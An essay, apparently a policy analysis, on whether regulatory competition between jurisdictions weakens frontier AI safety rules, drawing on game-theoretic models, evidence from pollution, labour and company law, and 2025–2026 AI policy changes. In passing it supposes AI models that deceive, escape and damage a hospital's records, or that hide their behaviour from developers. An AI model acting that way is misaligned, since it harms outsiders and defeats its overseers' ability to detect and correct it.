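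Revesz, restating a case he first made in 1992, turned this into a general challenge. He compared US states to shops selling firms the right to locate there, with taxes and regulations as the price. People usually welcome competition between shops, and few would want a law setting a minimum price for widgets. He argued that anyone who wants national minimum pollution standards should therefore explain why competition between states is different. He accepted that there are some differences, such as that a widget maker that keeps selling below cost goes bankrupt, while a state that neglects its residents' health carries on. But he considered this a political failure that would exist even without competition.

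He also argued that competition can make rules too strict. If a government is so eager for a prestigious factory that it charges the factory less tax than it spends on services for it, the government loses money on every new firm and can use strict environmental rules to keep some out.

Revesz argued that national standards can shift competition between states to other rules instead of ending it. Suppose one US state attracts firms with lax pollution rules but has strict worker safety rules, and another does the opposite. If Congress imposes strict pollution rules on both, the first state becomes less attractive to firms, and its obvious response is to weaken worker safety. Revesz concluded that only a national government that controlled every rule and tax could end such competition.

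The same could happen with AI. A country that agreed to keep its safety tests could still compete through tax breaks or cheap electricity for data centres. But for catastrophic risks, the losses from competition are not all alike. A country that gives away too much in tax breaks becomes poorer but can raise its taxes again later, whereas one that drops the tests that would have caught a dangerous model may be unable to undo the harm. Shifting competition from safety to taxes would therefore be well worth doing, even if countries kept competing.

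Oates himself later called this kind of model restrictive in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001). Such models assume that governments are too small to affect the national market for capital, don't act strategically towards their neighbours, and can levy whatever taxes they need. When these assumptions fail, he wrote, the theory typically predicts rules that are too lax. He still considered the theory inconclusive overall. He focused on the size of the distortion because the realistic alternative to local choice is often a uniform national standard, which is also inefficient.

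In the two-country model, whether a common standard is better than a race depends on the size of g. Suppose compliance costs 0.2 in one country and nothing in the other, so their ideal levels are 0.8 and 1. Relative to those ideals, a common standard of 0.9 would cause a total loss of 0.01. If g is 0.2, the race causes a loss of 0.04, so the countries should accept the common standard. If g were only 0.05, the race would cause a loss of 0.0025, and they would do better to set their own standards.

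### Why frontier AI breaks the assumptions

Frontier AI fits these assumptions badly. The governments that matter most, the United States and China, are large. Governments also respond to foreign competition, as the delay to part of the EU's AI Act showed. And a successful AI company probably brings in far more tax, including its employees' income tax, than it costs in public services, like the factory with the extra $10 million.

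In a perfectly competitive industry, new firms keep entering until none earns more than a normal return. Frontier AI has room for only a few developers, because training a model is very expensive and serving each additional customer costs much less. Developers that succeed may earn large rents, which are profits above what they would need to stay in business. A government can try to shift these rents from foreign firms to domestic ones.

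*Strategic Trade Policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) illustrates this with an aircraft example. Only Boeing and Airbus can make a certain type of airliner, and they sell their entire output to a third country. Without subsidies, each firm earns 25. If only Europe subsidises, Airbus produces more and Boeing produces less. Europe gets 35 after paying for the subsidy, and the United States gets 5. If both governments subsidise, prices fall and each country gets 10.

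Each government does better with a subsidy whatever the other does, because it gets 35 instead of 25 if the other doesn't subsidise, and 10 instead of 5 if the other does. So both subsidise and get 10 each, when they would have got 25 each if neither had. Under perfect competition there would be no profits to capture, and a subsidy would only make the planes cheaper for foreign buyers. The subsidy must also be credible, because Boeing would have no reason to retreat if it doubted that Europe would pay.

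A weak safety standard can take the place of the subsidy. Barrett (1994), in *Strategic Environmental-Policy and International-Trade*, showed that governments may have a reason to set weak pollution standards for industries in which a few firms compete internationally. By "weak" he meant that preventing a little more pollution would cost less than the damage that pollution does. In the two-country model, a country that chooses 0.7 sets a weak standard in this sense, because an extra unit of safety costs 0.1 to provide and prevents 0.3 of harm.

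But Barrett added that subsidies for exports or research are a more efficient way to help domestic firms than weakening standards. A government that wants its AI developers to win should pay for some of their research and keep its safety tests. Governments may not do this, because subsidies take public money and trade agreements restrict many export subsidies, while dropping a test costs the treasury nothing.

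Barrett also found that, depending on how firms compete, a government may do best with a standard that is too strict. Ulph's *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade* reached a similar result for firms that compete on price. If a stricter rule raises one firm's costs, that firm has to charge more, its rival can then charge more too, and both may earn higher profits. In the two-country model, g would then be negative. With g = −0.05, each country acting alone would choose a standard of 0.95, stricter than the 0.9 they would choose together.

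It isn't clear which description fits AI, because developers compete on price but also order computing capacity years in advance and race to release first. When firms compete by committing to capacity, lower costs let one firm expand and make its rival cut back, as Airbus did, so governments are tempted to set lax rules. The race to release first adds to that temptation, because safety tests take time as well as money. Lax rules therefore seem more likely for frontier models, though nobody has measured g for AI.

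The aircraft example may also overstate g. Several developers with nearly identical models could compete away their profits, leaving no rents, although a government that merely expects rents has the same reason to relax its rules. If foreigners own much of a developer, most of its profits go abroad, and the government gains mainly from taxes and high wages. The airliners in the example are also all sold to a third country, so neither government has to worry about high fares or crashes at home. AI developers sell to voters in their own countries, which gives governments a reason to consider prices and safety there.

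### How firms respond

Besides moving to wherever costs are lowest, firms can break rules, threaten to leave and lobby several governments at once. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) describe this as a game. In their "local" version, a government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, firms choose to comply or evade. If they evade, the government chooses to step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion. Finally, firms can leave the market.

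Whether a firm obeys a safety law, breaks it or leaves the country depends heavily on the size of the market. Suppose Larkfield earns $4 million a year in a small country whose AI law would cost it $6 million a year to obey. If the country catches half of all violations and fines each offender $3 million, breaking the law still leaves Larkfield with $2.5 million on average. The country could raise the fine above $8 million, but then Larkfield would leave rather than comply. In a country where Larkfield earns $40 million, a fine above $12 million would make it obey the same law. A small country may therefore keep its law weak to stop firms from leaving, even if no other government is competing with it.

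Their "global" version adds other governments, which compete for investment and sometimes try to export their own rules. Each version has four possible outcomes.

| Version | Outcome | When it is likely | Example or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | No regulation | Harm seems small, enforcement is too expensive, or industry has captured the government | Firms operate freely and citizens bear the risk |
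| Local | Compliance and local adaptation | Evasion costs more than compliance, or firms fear tougher rules later | Firms adapt their models to local law |
| Local | Partial evasion | The government lacks the skill or will to close loopholes | Careful firms compete with firms that ignore the law |
| Local | Withdrawal | Compliance costs more than the market is worth | Google left China over censorship |
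| Global | Multiple local regimes | Compliance is cheap and firms don't need one product for all markets | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States |
| Global | Harmonization | Differences between laws become too expensive | Merger rules |
| Global | One jurisdiction's rules spread (the "Brussels effect") | A large market regulates early and strictly | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers |
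| Global | Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules at any cost | China's controls on training data and foreign AI systems |

The table has no separate row for a race to the bottom, but Lancieri and colleagues worry about one. They fear that governments will all adopt the weak rules that companies want, which they call the "real and ultimate risk". This is a useful warning against judging laws by how similar they are. In the two-country model, for example, A and B have identical standards because both end up at 0.7.

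They expect something closer to fragmentation, with governments insisting on independence over computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperating only where it clearly benefits them. They think a single global regime or a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. The journal article behind their essay, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), adds that governments face a trade-off, because firms can exploit gaps between their laws, but the market splits if each government tries to close those gaps on its own terms. Groups of countries with similar interests might harmonize their rules, though the high stakes push governments towards isolation.

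The framework is better for sorting events than for predicting them. It lists the choices and what makes each more attractive, but it doesn't measure how large the benefits and drawbacks are. Almost anything governments did about AI would fit somewhere in the table. The forecast of fragmentation depends on the paper's interpretation of politics in 2025, particularly the Trump administration's turn towards light regulation, rather than on the game itself.

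### When slowing developers down helps

A government deciding whether to match a rival's weaker rules needs to know how dangerous it is for developers to rush. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a mathematical model of this question. Teams, which could be companies or countries, race through a series of rounds towards a large prize. A careful team pays for safety and moves at a speed of 1. A careless team saves that money and moves at a higher speed (written v here, since s already stands for strictness), but if it is careless throughout, it has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Over time, teams copy the behaviour of those that do better.

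Suppose two teams are in a short race where the prize matters far more than any income along the way, and a careless team moves v = 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. The prize divided by the number of rounds is set to 1. If both teams are careful, they get 0.5 each. If both are careless, they finish sooner but have a probability p of losing everything, so each expects 0.75 × (1 − p). If only one is careless, it expects 1.5 × (1 − p) and the careful team gets nothing.

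With p = 0.6, two careless teams expect 0.3 each, which is worse than the 0.5 they would get by both being careful. But a careless team expects 0.6 against a careful one, so carelessness pays whatever the rival does. This is the same trap again, and regulation helps everyone in the race. At other levels of risk it doesn't:

| Probability of disaster for a careless team (v = 1.5) | Best for the teams together | What the teams do | Effect of requiring care |
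|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Carelessness | Carelessness | Harmful |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Care | Carelessness | Helpful |
| Above 0.78 | Care | Care | Unnecessary |

The lower boundary, 1 − 1/v, is the risk at which two careless teams do as well as two careful ones. The upper boundary, 1 − 1/(3v), is the risk above which a team that is equally likely to meet a careful or a careless rival does better by being careful. With more than two teams, the range in which regulation helps extends to higher risks and the range in which teams are careful without regulation disappears, because it becomes more likely that at least one team will cut corners and win.

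Han and colleagues also tested teams that start out careful and then copy their rival's last move. These teams make little difference in a short race, which is discouraging for developers that promise to be careful as long as their competitors are.

In a long race, income along the way matters more than the distant prize, and careful teams do much better. Teams still choose the wrong behaviour in a middle range, but they do so by being too careful, and in the model it would be better to encourage risk. Governments therefore need to know both how risky haste is and how long the race will last. Han and colleagues had no data on either, and said they built a model because data were hard to get.

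The finding that regulation can do harm also depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues add up the racing teams' payoffs. They also consider disasters that hurt other teams, but not harm to people outside the race. At p = 0.2, two careless teams each expect a payoff of 0.6 instead of 0.5, a joint gain of 0.2. If their haste also imposes more than 0.2 of expected harm on the public, society is better off making them slow down. For a technology that might help start a pandemic, the public's share of the harm could easily be the largest, so the range in which regulation backfires is probably much smaller than the table suggests.

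The same group later looked for a rule that doesn't require the government to know the risk. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that punishing all unsafe behaviour reduces it where it is harmful, but also where the teams would gain from it. The group then let teams choose whether to promise to be safe, and punished only those that broke their promise. This greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range without holding teams back in the low-risk range. The need for regulation also fell when some teams had far more connections and influence than others, as large AI companies do.

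This result depends on a penalty for breaking a promise. The White House accord has none, so the model gives no reason to expect it to work. California's SB 53 is closer to the model because large developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, although the law requires them to write one.

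## What happened with pollution, labour and company law

Researchers have looked for races to the bottom in older industries for decades and have found fewer than the theory might suggest. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed the research on labour, the environment, company law, and banking and finance. They argued that a race occurs only if firms move across borders because regulation differs and governments set their rules to influence those moves. They concluded that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances.

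More often, each place's own politics kept its rules different from its neighbours'. Where rules converged, governments had usually harmonized them deliberately or copied each other, much as New York copied California's frontier AI law.

This is less reassuring about frontier AI than it sounds, because the first condition doesn't cover governments that relax rules to help firms they already have. Some of the evidence on pollution has also changed since 2016.

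### Pollution

US pollution law is a good place to look for a race to the bottom because Congress sets many of the standards and the states do much of the enforcing. A state that wants to please a factory can't weaken the federal standard, but it can inspect the factory less often or fine it less. In the 1990s, for example, hog waste washed down Virginia's Pagan River towards Chesapeake Bay. The federal Environmental Protection Agency sued Smithfield Foods, the East Coast's largest pork producer, and accused Virginia's governor of lax enforcement, according to The American Prospect (2001).

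Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, examined how US states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste each year from 1985 to 2000. He found that each state's enforcement followed that of the states it competes with for investment. In a race to the bottom, however, Ohio should cut its inspections to keep up if Indiana halves its own, but do nothing if Indiana doubles them, because Ohio would then have the advantage. Konisky didn't find this lopsided pattern. In his doctoral thesis, he reported that competition led some states to weaken enforcement and others to strengthen it.

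He has since revised this conclusion. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of enforcement of federal surface mining and air pollution rules and found the lopsided pattern. For mining, it was stronger under Republican presidents. One plausible reason is that the federal government then supervised the states less closely.

The newer result deserves more weight for air pollution because it covers more than twice as many years. It doesn't cover water or hazardous waste, where the 2007 finding may still hold. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, based on a survey of state environmental managers, found that they are sensitive to how their decisions affect industry. This is consistent with competition between governments, but it could also be ordinary concern for local jobs.

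The evidence for a race between countries is weaker. Frankel's *The Environment and Globalization* (2003) reviewed the statistical research and found little sign that openness to trade undermines environmental regulation on average. Trade seemed to help with some pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide. Wheeler's *Racing to the Bottom?* argued that the theory is wrong about the politics of pollution in developing countries, where people who breathe dirty air also put pressure on polluters. Another common explanation is that pollution control costs most firms too little to determine where they build.

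Neither explanation carries over easily to frontier AI. A safety test may burden a developer mainly by delaying a release, which matters a lot in a close race. People can also often see pollution, whereas they see no sign that a developer has skipped a test for deception until something goes wrong. In 1969, debris in Cleveland's Cuyahoga River caught fire and an offshore oil well fouled the beaches of Santa Barbara. The two disasters became national symbols of a race to the bottom, according to Graham's *Environmental Protection & the States* (1998). Congress passed major environmental laws soon afterwards.

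### Standards that never rise

Competition can also do harm even when no government weakens its rules. In the earlier model of two countries, both would choose a strictness of 0.9 if they decided together, and 0.7 if they competed. If both start at 0.3, each raises its standard to 0.7 and stops there. Their citizens end up as badly off as if both had started at 0.9 and cut to 0.7, even though an observer would see both governments getting stricter.

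*Stuck In the Mud?* (1997) proposed that global competition slows improvement in environmental policy instead of reversing it. In 1999 Gareth Porter called a similar idea "stuck at the bottom", and thought it described industrializing countries better than a race to the bottom did. Others call this effect "regulatory chill".

Some American states have passed laws that forbid their own environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, compared when states adopted these laws and how broad they were to test whether competition for investment was behind them, and found that it helped drive their spread. Such a law may change nothing at first if the state was only meeting the federal minimum anyway. Its effect comes years later, when officials learn of a new danger and can't set rules stricter than the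 federal ones to address it.

For frontier AI, this seems a more important risk than falling standards, because most jurisdictions have no frontier law to weaken. Most of the damage would be bills that never pass and duties that are removed before the final vote, which a count of repeals would miss. Ordinary lobbying can also cause these outcomes, as it may have in California.

### Labour rights

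The best-known test for labour is *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), which covers 135 countries over 17 years. It found that when other countries' labour standards fall, a country tends to lower its own, and that this is clearer in enforcement than in written law.

An earlier version of the paper, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), explains the method in detail, using data on 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. The data come from an index of 37 kinds of violation of workers' collective rights, such as restrictions on unions or strikes, which scores each country's laws and practices separately. For each country and year, Davies and Vadlamannati averaged the scores of all the other countries, giving larger economies more weight. They then tested whether the country's own score moved with that average, after allowing for factors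 such as its income, openness to trade and level of democracy.

A one-point fall in all other countries' scores led a country to lower its own by 0.41 points. A fairly typical fall elsewhere (one standard deviation, or 2.4 points) lowered a country's score by 3.8%.

| What Davies and Vadlamannati measured (2011 version) | Fall in a country's score after a typical fall elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Laws and practices together | 3.8% |
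| Practices only | 3.0% |
| Laws only | No reliable effect |
| Laws and practices, countries with weaker standards | 5.1% |
| Practices only, countries with stronger standards | 0.8% |

(The last two rows compare each country only with others in the same group, and the result for laws depended on how the averages were weighted.)

Weakening enforcement is an attractive way for a government to compete because it draws less criticism than repealing a law. In the same data, countries that had ratified two international conventions on union rights had better labour laws but worse practices. Ratification may not have caused either, but a government that signs an AI safety treaty could similarly pass the law it promised and then understaff the agency that enforces it.

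Standards that move together don't prove a race, since workers could also see better conditions abroad and demand them at home. Davies and Vadlamannati favour the race explanation because both laws and practices got worse over the period. However, when they let each year have its own average level, the relationship between countries' standards became strongly negative. They argue that this is an artefact of the method, and later researchers have taken the same problem seriously, but the result is still a reason for caution.

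Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, think the earlier tests had more basic faults. In a race to the bottom, countries should follow each other down, but the tests did not separate falls in standards from rises. They also often compared countries with the wrong rivals. Cambodia's government presumably cares a lot about labour rights in China, which exports huge quantities of similar goods, and much less about labour rights in an equally large economy that exports different goods.

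They therefore weighted each rival by how similar its exports were and how much it exported, and looked only at countries whose rivals' union rights had got worse in the previous year. They used two datasets, one covering 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and the other 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. In both, the estimated effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Union rights had deteriorated in many countries, but competition for export markets didn't seem to be the reason.

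They also tested whether competition stops governments from raising standards, which some scholars had considered impossible to prove because nobody can observe a rule that a government didn't tighten. They checked whether countries raised their standards after their rivals did. If so, fear of those rivals had probably been holding them back. The researchers found no evidence of this either.

These results contradict Davies and Vadlamannati less directly than they seem to, because they concern competition for exports, while Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for investment. A government might well ignore unions to attract a car factory but not to sell more shirts.

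Export competition is the closer match for the rivalry between American and Chinese AI developers, so the lack of an effect is mildly encouraging. But shirt exporters have many competitors, and few politicians believe that national security depends on leading the world in shirt exports. Those beliefs matter because, as Davies and Vadlamannati point out, a race can start even if lower standards attract no investment, as long as politicians think they do.

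### Company law

A race between governments should be easiest to find in company law, because moving costs a company so little. An American company can register in any US state, wherever it does business, and its choice mainly affects disputes between its directors and shareholders. Delaware, a tiny state, has long been the favourite of large public companies and earns substantial revenue from registering them.

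In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that Delaware had won this business by writing laws that suited managers at shareholders' expense, and that other states had joined a "race for the bottom". He wanted Congress to set federal standards. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that competition gives shareholders what they want, and so produces a race to the top (Ahdieh 2012). He reasoned that if Delaware's law let managers cheat investors, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Managers who needed to raise money would then have a reason to register somewhere with better rules.

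Later research suggests that both men overestimated how hard the states compete. Firms could move their registration almost for free, but few governments tried hard to attract them. Most companies that don't register in Delaware stay registered where they have their headquarters. Shareholder protection has fallen only modestly since 1900 in Delaware, in Illinois and in a model law that many states have copied. Once federal rules are included, it has risen significantly since the 1930s. Romano notes that other countries with federal systems of company law have nothing like Delaware.

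Competition may have become fiercer since most of this research was done. Tesla moved its registration from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and in 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a company's controlling owner.

Frontier AI differs from company law in two ways. First, a developer can't escape a law on sales by registering elsewhere, which is a reason for optimism. Second, the people harmed may have no influence over what the developer pays. Winter's race to the top works because the shareholders whom bad rules would hurt also set the share price. A hospital that loses its records to an escaped AI model may never have owned the developer's shares or bought anything from it, so it can't make the developer pay in advance for carelessness. For harm to outsiders, Cary's pessimism seems the better guide, even if he was wrong about shareholders.

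### Token sales after 2017

Digital finance offers a more recent example of firms responding to stricter rules. In an initial coin offering, a new venture raises money by selling digital tokens online. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in a report that the tokens sold by one such venture, The DAO, were securities, which meant that many other token sales probably fell under US securities law too.

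*Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) counted offerings in eight regions of the world each month from 2014 to 2021. Europe's monthly average rose from 2.6 before the report to 18.7 afterwards, while the other seven regions' average rose from 0.5 to 2.7 per region. The paper's main result is that Europe's increase was about 14 offerings a month larger than the average increase in the other regions.

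This figure probably makes the shift look larger than it was. Token sales were booming everywhere, and Europe's share of them rose only from 43% before the report to 50% after it. If Europe had grown in the same proportion as everywhere else, it would have reached about 14 offerings a month anyway, so only the remaining four or five suggest a shift. However, Sharma and colleagues also tested proportional changes and still found a statistically significant increase.

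Leaving out six European crypto hubs, including Switzerland, Britain and Malta, reduced the estimate from 13.9 to 5.7, so these places accounted for much but not all of the increase. In tests that treated another region as the affected one, the largest estimate was 4.4, for Asia. The estimate for North America was 1.3, although one would expect a negative number for the region that issuers were supposedly leaving.

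Sharma and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the American report caused the shift. They had only eight regions to compare, and crypto markets and foreign regulation also changed around the same time. Their data may also reflect where ventures registered more than where people worked.

Even so, token sales come closer than the other cases to meeting both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions. Issuers could move cheaply, and Malta, Gibraltar and Liechtenstein passed laws to attract them. If offerings did move, the stricter American approach shifted some of the risk elsewhere without necessarily reducing it.

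A large AI developer is much less mobile than a token issuer, which needs little more than a registered company and a website. A small group that modifies an openly published model and distributes it online is more like a token issuer. It could work from almost anywhere, and it may have no customers that a regulator could threaten to cut off.

### What a frontier developer would have to move

A frontier developer depends on data centres, specialist staff and customers, and a lax jurisdiction can't attract all three equally well.

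Data centres resemble factories in that a company can't move a finished one but can build the next one elsewhere. It can also rent computing power abroad. Governments could therefore compete for new data centres by offering weak rules on training, much as they might compete for a new steelworks. Power, land and chips probably affect the choice of location more than safety rules do, just as pollution control rarely decides where a factory goes. Safety rules could matter more if a law added months to every training run.

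Staff can move too, but they have families and other job offers, so a developer that relocated to avoid safety tests might lose some of the people it most needs. Customers are the least mobile of the three, so large markets have more bargaining power than small ones. The size of an economy may also have mattered in pollution regulation. In *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), Konisky found that states with smaller economies responded somewhat more to their competitors, though he found little support for a race overall.

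Rules on training and internal use are the most exposed to competition. They are also harder for outsiders to check than rules on sales, which makes lax enforcement tempting. A government could help its developers without repealing anything. Its agency could accept a vague safety framework, ask no questions about an incident report, or decide not to sue. To detect this, researchers would need yearly counts of information requests, investigations and penalties in each jurisdiction, like the enforcement records Konisky used for pollution.

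## What governments have done to AI rules since 2025

Between January 2025 and the end of 2026, several governments repealed, delayed or softened AI rules while talking about China or competitiveness. Two years of data is too little for the kind of statistical tests researchers ran on pollution and labour rights, so the evidence has to come from individual decisions.

### What would count as a race

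A decision is good evidence of a race if the government weakened or dropped a safety rule, cited a foreign rival as a reason, and did more than repair a rule that wasn't working.

The first condition excludes speeches about beating China that don't change the law. The second excludes ordinary lobbying by domestic firms. The third is the hardest to judge, because a government can describe almost any cut as a simplification. One way to judge it is to check whether the change fixes only the fault the government complained about.

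The test can give false positives, because a politician who dislikes regulation may cite China to persuade people but would have repealed the rule anyway. It also misses regulatory chill, because there is no decision to examine when a government never proposes a rule.

### The EU delays its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that works as a safety component in a lift. These duties are separate from those for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the high-risk duties was due to apply.

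| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes for testing AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
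| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |

According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties were delayed because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, and neither were some of the national authorities and assessment procedures. A company selling a hiring tool would have faced legal duties in August 2026 without an agreed way to show that it met them, so postponing the duties looks like a reasonable fix.

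If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, the law also lets it keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change. The original Act already had this grace period, but the delay gives companies up to 16 more months to qualify for it. This matters more for a machine that stays on sale for ten years than for software that changes every few weeks.

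The Omnibus also relaxed a duty unrelated to the missing standards. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. It also removed industrial machinery from most of the AI Act's direct reach. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, so whether protection weakens for machinery depends on requirements that officials have not yet written.

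The EU openly aimed to become more competitive. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) presents the package as part of a plan to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms, by the end of 2029. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, a Cypriot minister called the law a step "towards a more competitive European Union" but named no rival country. Lawfare interprets the change of course as an effort to avoid being left behind in the AI race, after a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, found that Europe had fallen short in technology.

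### Pressure from Washington

The United States also wanted Europe to relax its digital rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hit American companies (Euronews 2025). The following month the Commission was still rejecting calls to pause the AI Act. By early November its spokesman spoke of concerns from industry and member countries, but insisted that a third country could not decide the matter (Bloomberg's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025)). The Commission published the proposal on 19 November. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* reported that it had acted partly under American pressure, and Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) said one aim of the proposal was to head off criticism from big technology companies.

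Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made the link between trade and regulation explicit five days after the proposal, when he offered the EU a deal on steel and aluminium if it rolled back its technology rules. Both metals faced a 50% American tariff. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, refused, according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). Lutnick's offer came too late to have caused the proposal, but the US had also threatened tariffs in August, which was early enough to have done so.

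A government that threatens tariffs penalizes another country's strictness instead of undercutting it, so the threat isn't quite a race. In the earlier model of two countries, the threat of an added penalty of 0.1 for each unit of strictness would lower a country's chosen strictness from 0.7 to 0.6, even if its firms neither gained nor lost any customers. A promise by both countries not to relax their own rules wouldn't solve this problem unless they also promised not to threaten each other.

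### What the Omnibus tightened

Under the new ban, a company may not sell an AI system intended to make the forbidden material. It also may not sell a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has no reasonable safeguards against it. Users break the ban only if they make the material on purpose. The part on intimate images does not cover cartoons or images made with the person's explicit consent.

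The ban followed the scandal over Grok's sexual images of real people, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The Omnibus also expanded what the EU's AI Office supervises, including AI products built on a general-purpose model by another company in the model developer's corporate group. It did not change the duties on the most capable models. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Act's transparency duties, which include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, also took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

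The EU kept its rules on developing models and postponed those on uses and products, where a government has less to gain from undercutting its rivals. The theory of a race doesn't predict this pattern. Perhaps the reason is that Europe has few frontier developers to help but many manufacturers and software firms that would have had to pay for compliance. Wanting to protect those firms would be a competitive motive of sorts, but missing standards, domestic lobbying and American threats explain the delay at least as well.

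### The United States drops its safety order

The American repeal of January 2025 fits the test much better. Three days after revoking President Biden's reporting requirements for very large models, Trump signed an order promising to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House called the old requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership, as Abiri documents in the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). A week after the repeal, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that Biden's order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

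The administration did not replace the old reporting duty, so this was more than a repair. Competition with China may not have been the motive. The Republican Party had promised to repeal the order in its 2024 election platform, so Trump might well have dropped it even if China had no AI industry.

President Trump partly reversed course in June 2026. An executive order of 2 June asked agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August for developers to work with the government before releasing their most powerful models, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The government first determines whether a model is powerful enough to be covered. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, who use their early access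 to protect critical infrastructure. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* calls this a notable departure for an administration that had consistently resisted anything that might slow AI down. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes it as the first of Trump's orders to give the federal government a role in assessing what advanced models can do.

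A stronger draft of the order, from May, allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign on 21 May but postponed, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell (2026), *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the newsletter binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

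Both the draft and the final order ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, though some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. Trump's hesitation cut the time that officials could have with a model by two thirds, but the plan was already voluntary before then.

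No existing rule became weaker in June, so the order fails the first condition. It is a better example of fear of rivals limiting how far a standard rises. Even so, the voluntary system has had some use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model before release, according to Axios (2026). Because the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, outsiders can't judge how demanding the review was.

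### Asking other countries to regulate lightly

In September 2026 the United States hosted G20 ministers in North Carolina and asked them to adopt the "Carolina Principles". All members endorsed the principles on 2 September, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The document isn't binding and favours existing industry regulators over new AI agencies. Outlook Business linked the American push to a wish to preserve the country's advantage over China, though China also endorsed the principles.

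In the two-country model, a lax country does better against a strict rival than against an equally lax one, so a government that only wanted to win a race should hope that other countries stay strict. The request makes more sense as trade policy, because American developers sell all over the world and foreign rules on sales cost them money wherever they sell. It is probably no coincidence that Lutnick, who announced the agreement, had also offered Europe the steel deal.

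*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) leaves governments a lot of freedom, calling on members to develop their own policies and preserve their sovereignty. An accompanying statement by the G20 ministers accepts new regulation for problems that existing frameworks can't address. A model that hides its behaviour from its own developer would seem to be such a problem. However, TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* describes the principles as favouring rules on demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones, which could delay rules on catastrophic risks until a catastrophe has happened.

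At the meeting, Elon Musk criticised European regulation, but Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, disagreed with the hosts and urged the governments to establish safety testing, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. The EU endorsed the principles days after its AI Office sent AI developers its first formal demands for information. The principles have had no obvious effect on the law so far.

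### Countries that legislated anyway

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after the American repeal and while the EU was preparing its delay. Under Article 31, companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI. Article 32 requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to monitor safety incidents. The government set that threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. Companies have extra duties when they supply AI for uses that can greatly affect people's lives or rights, such as health care.

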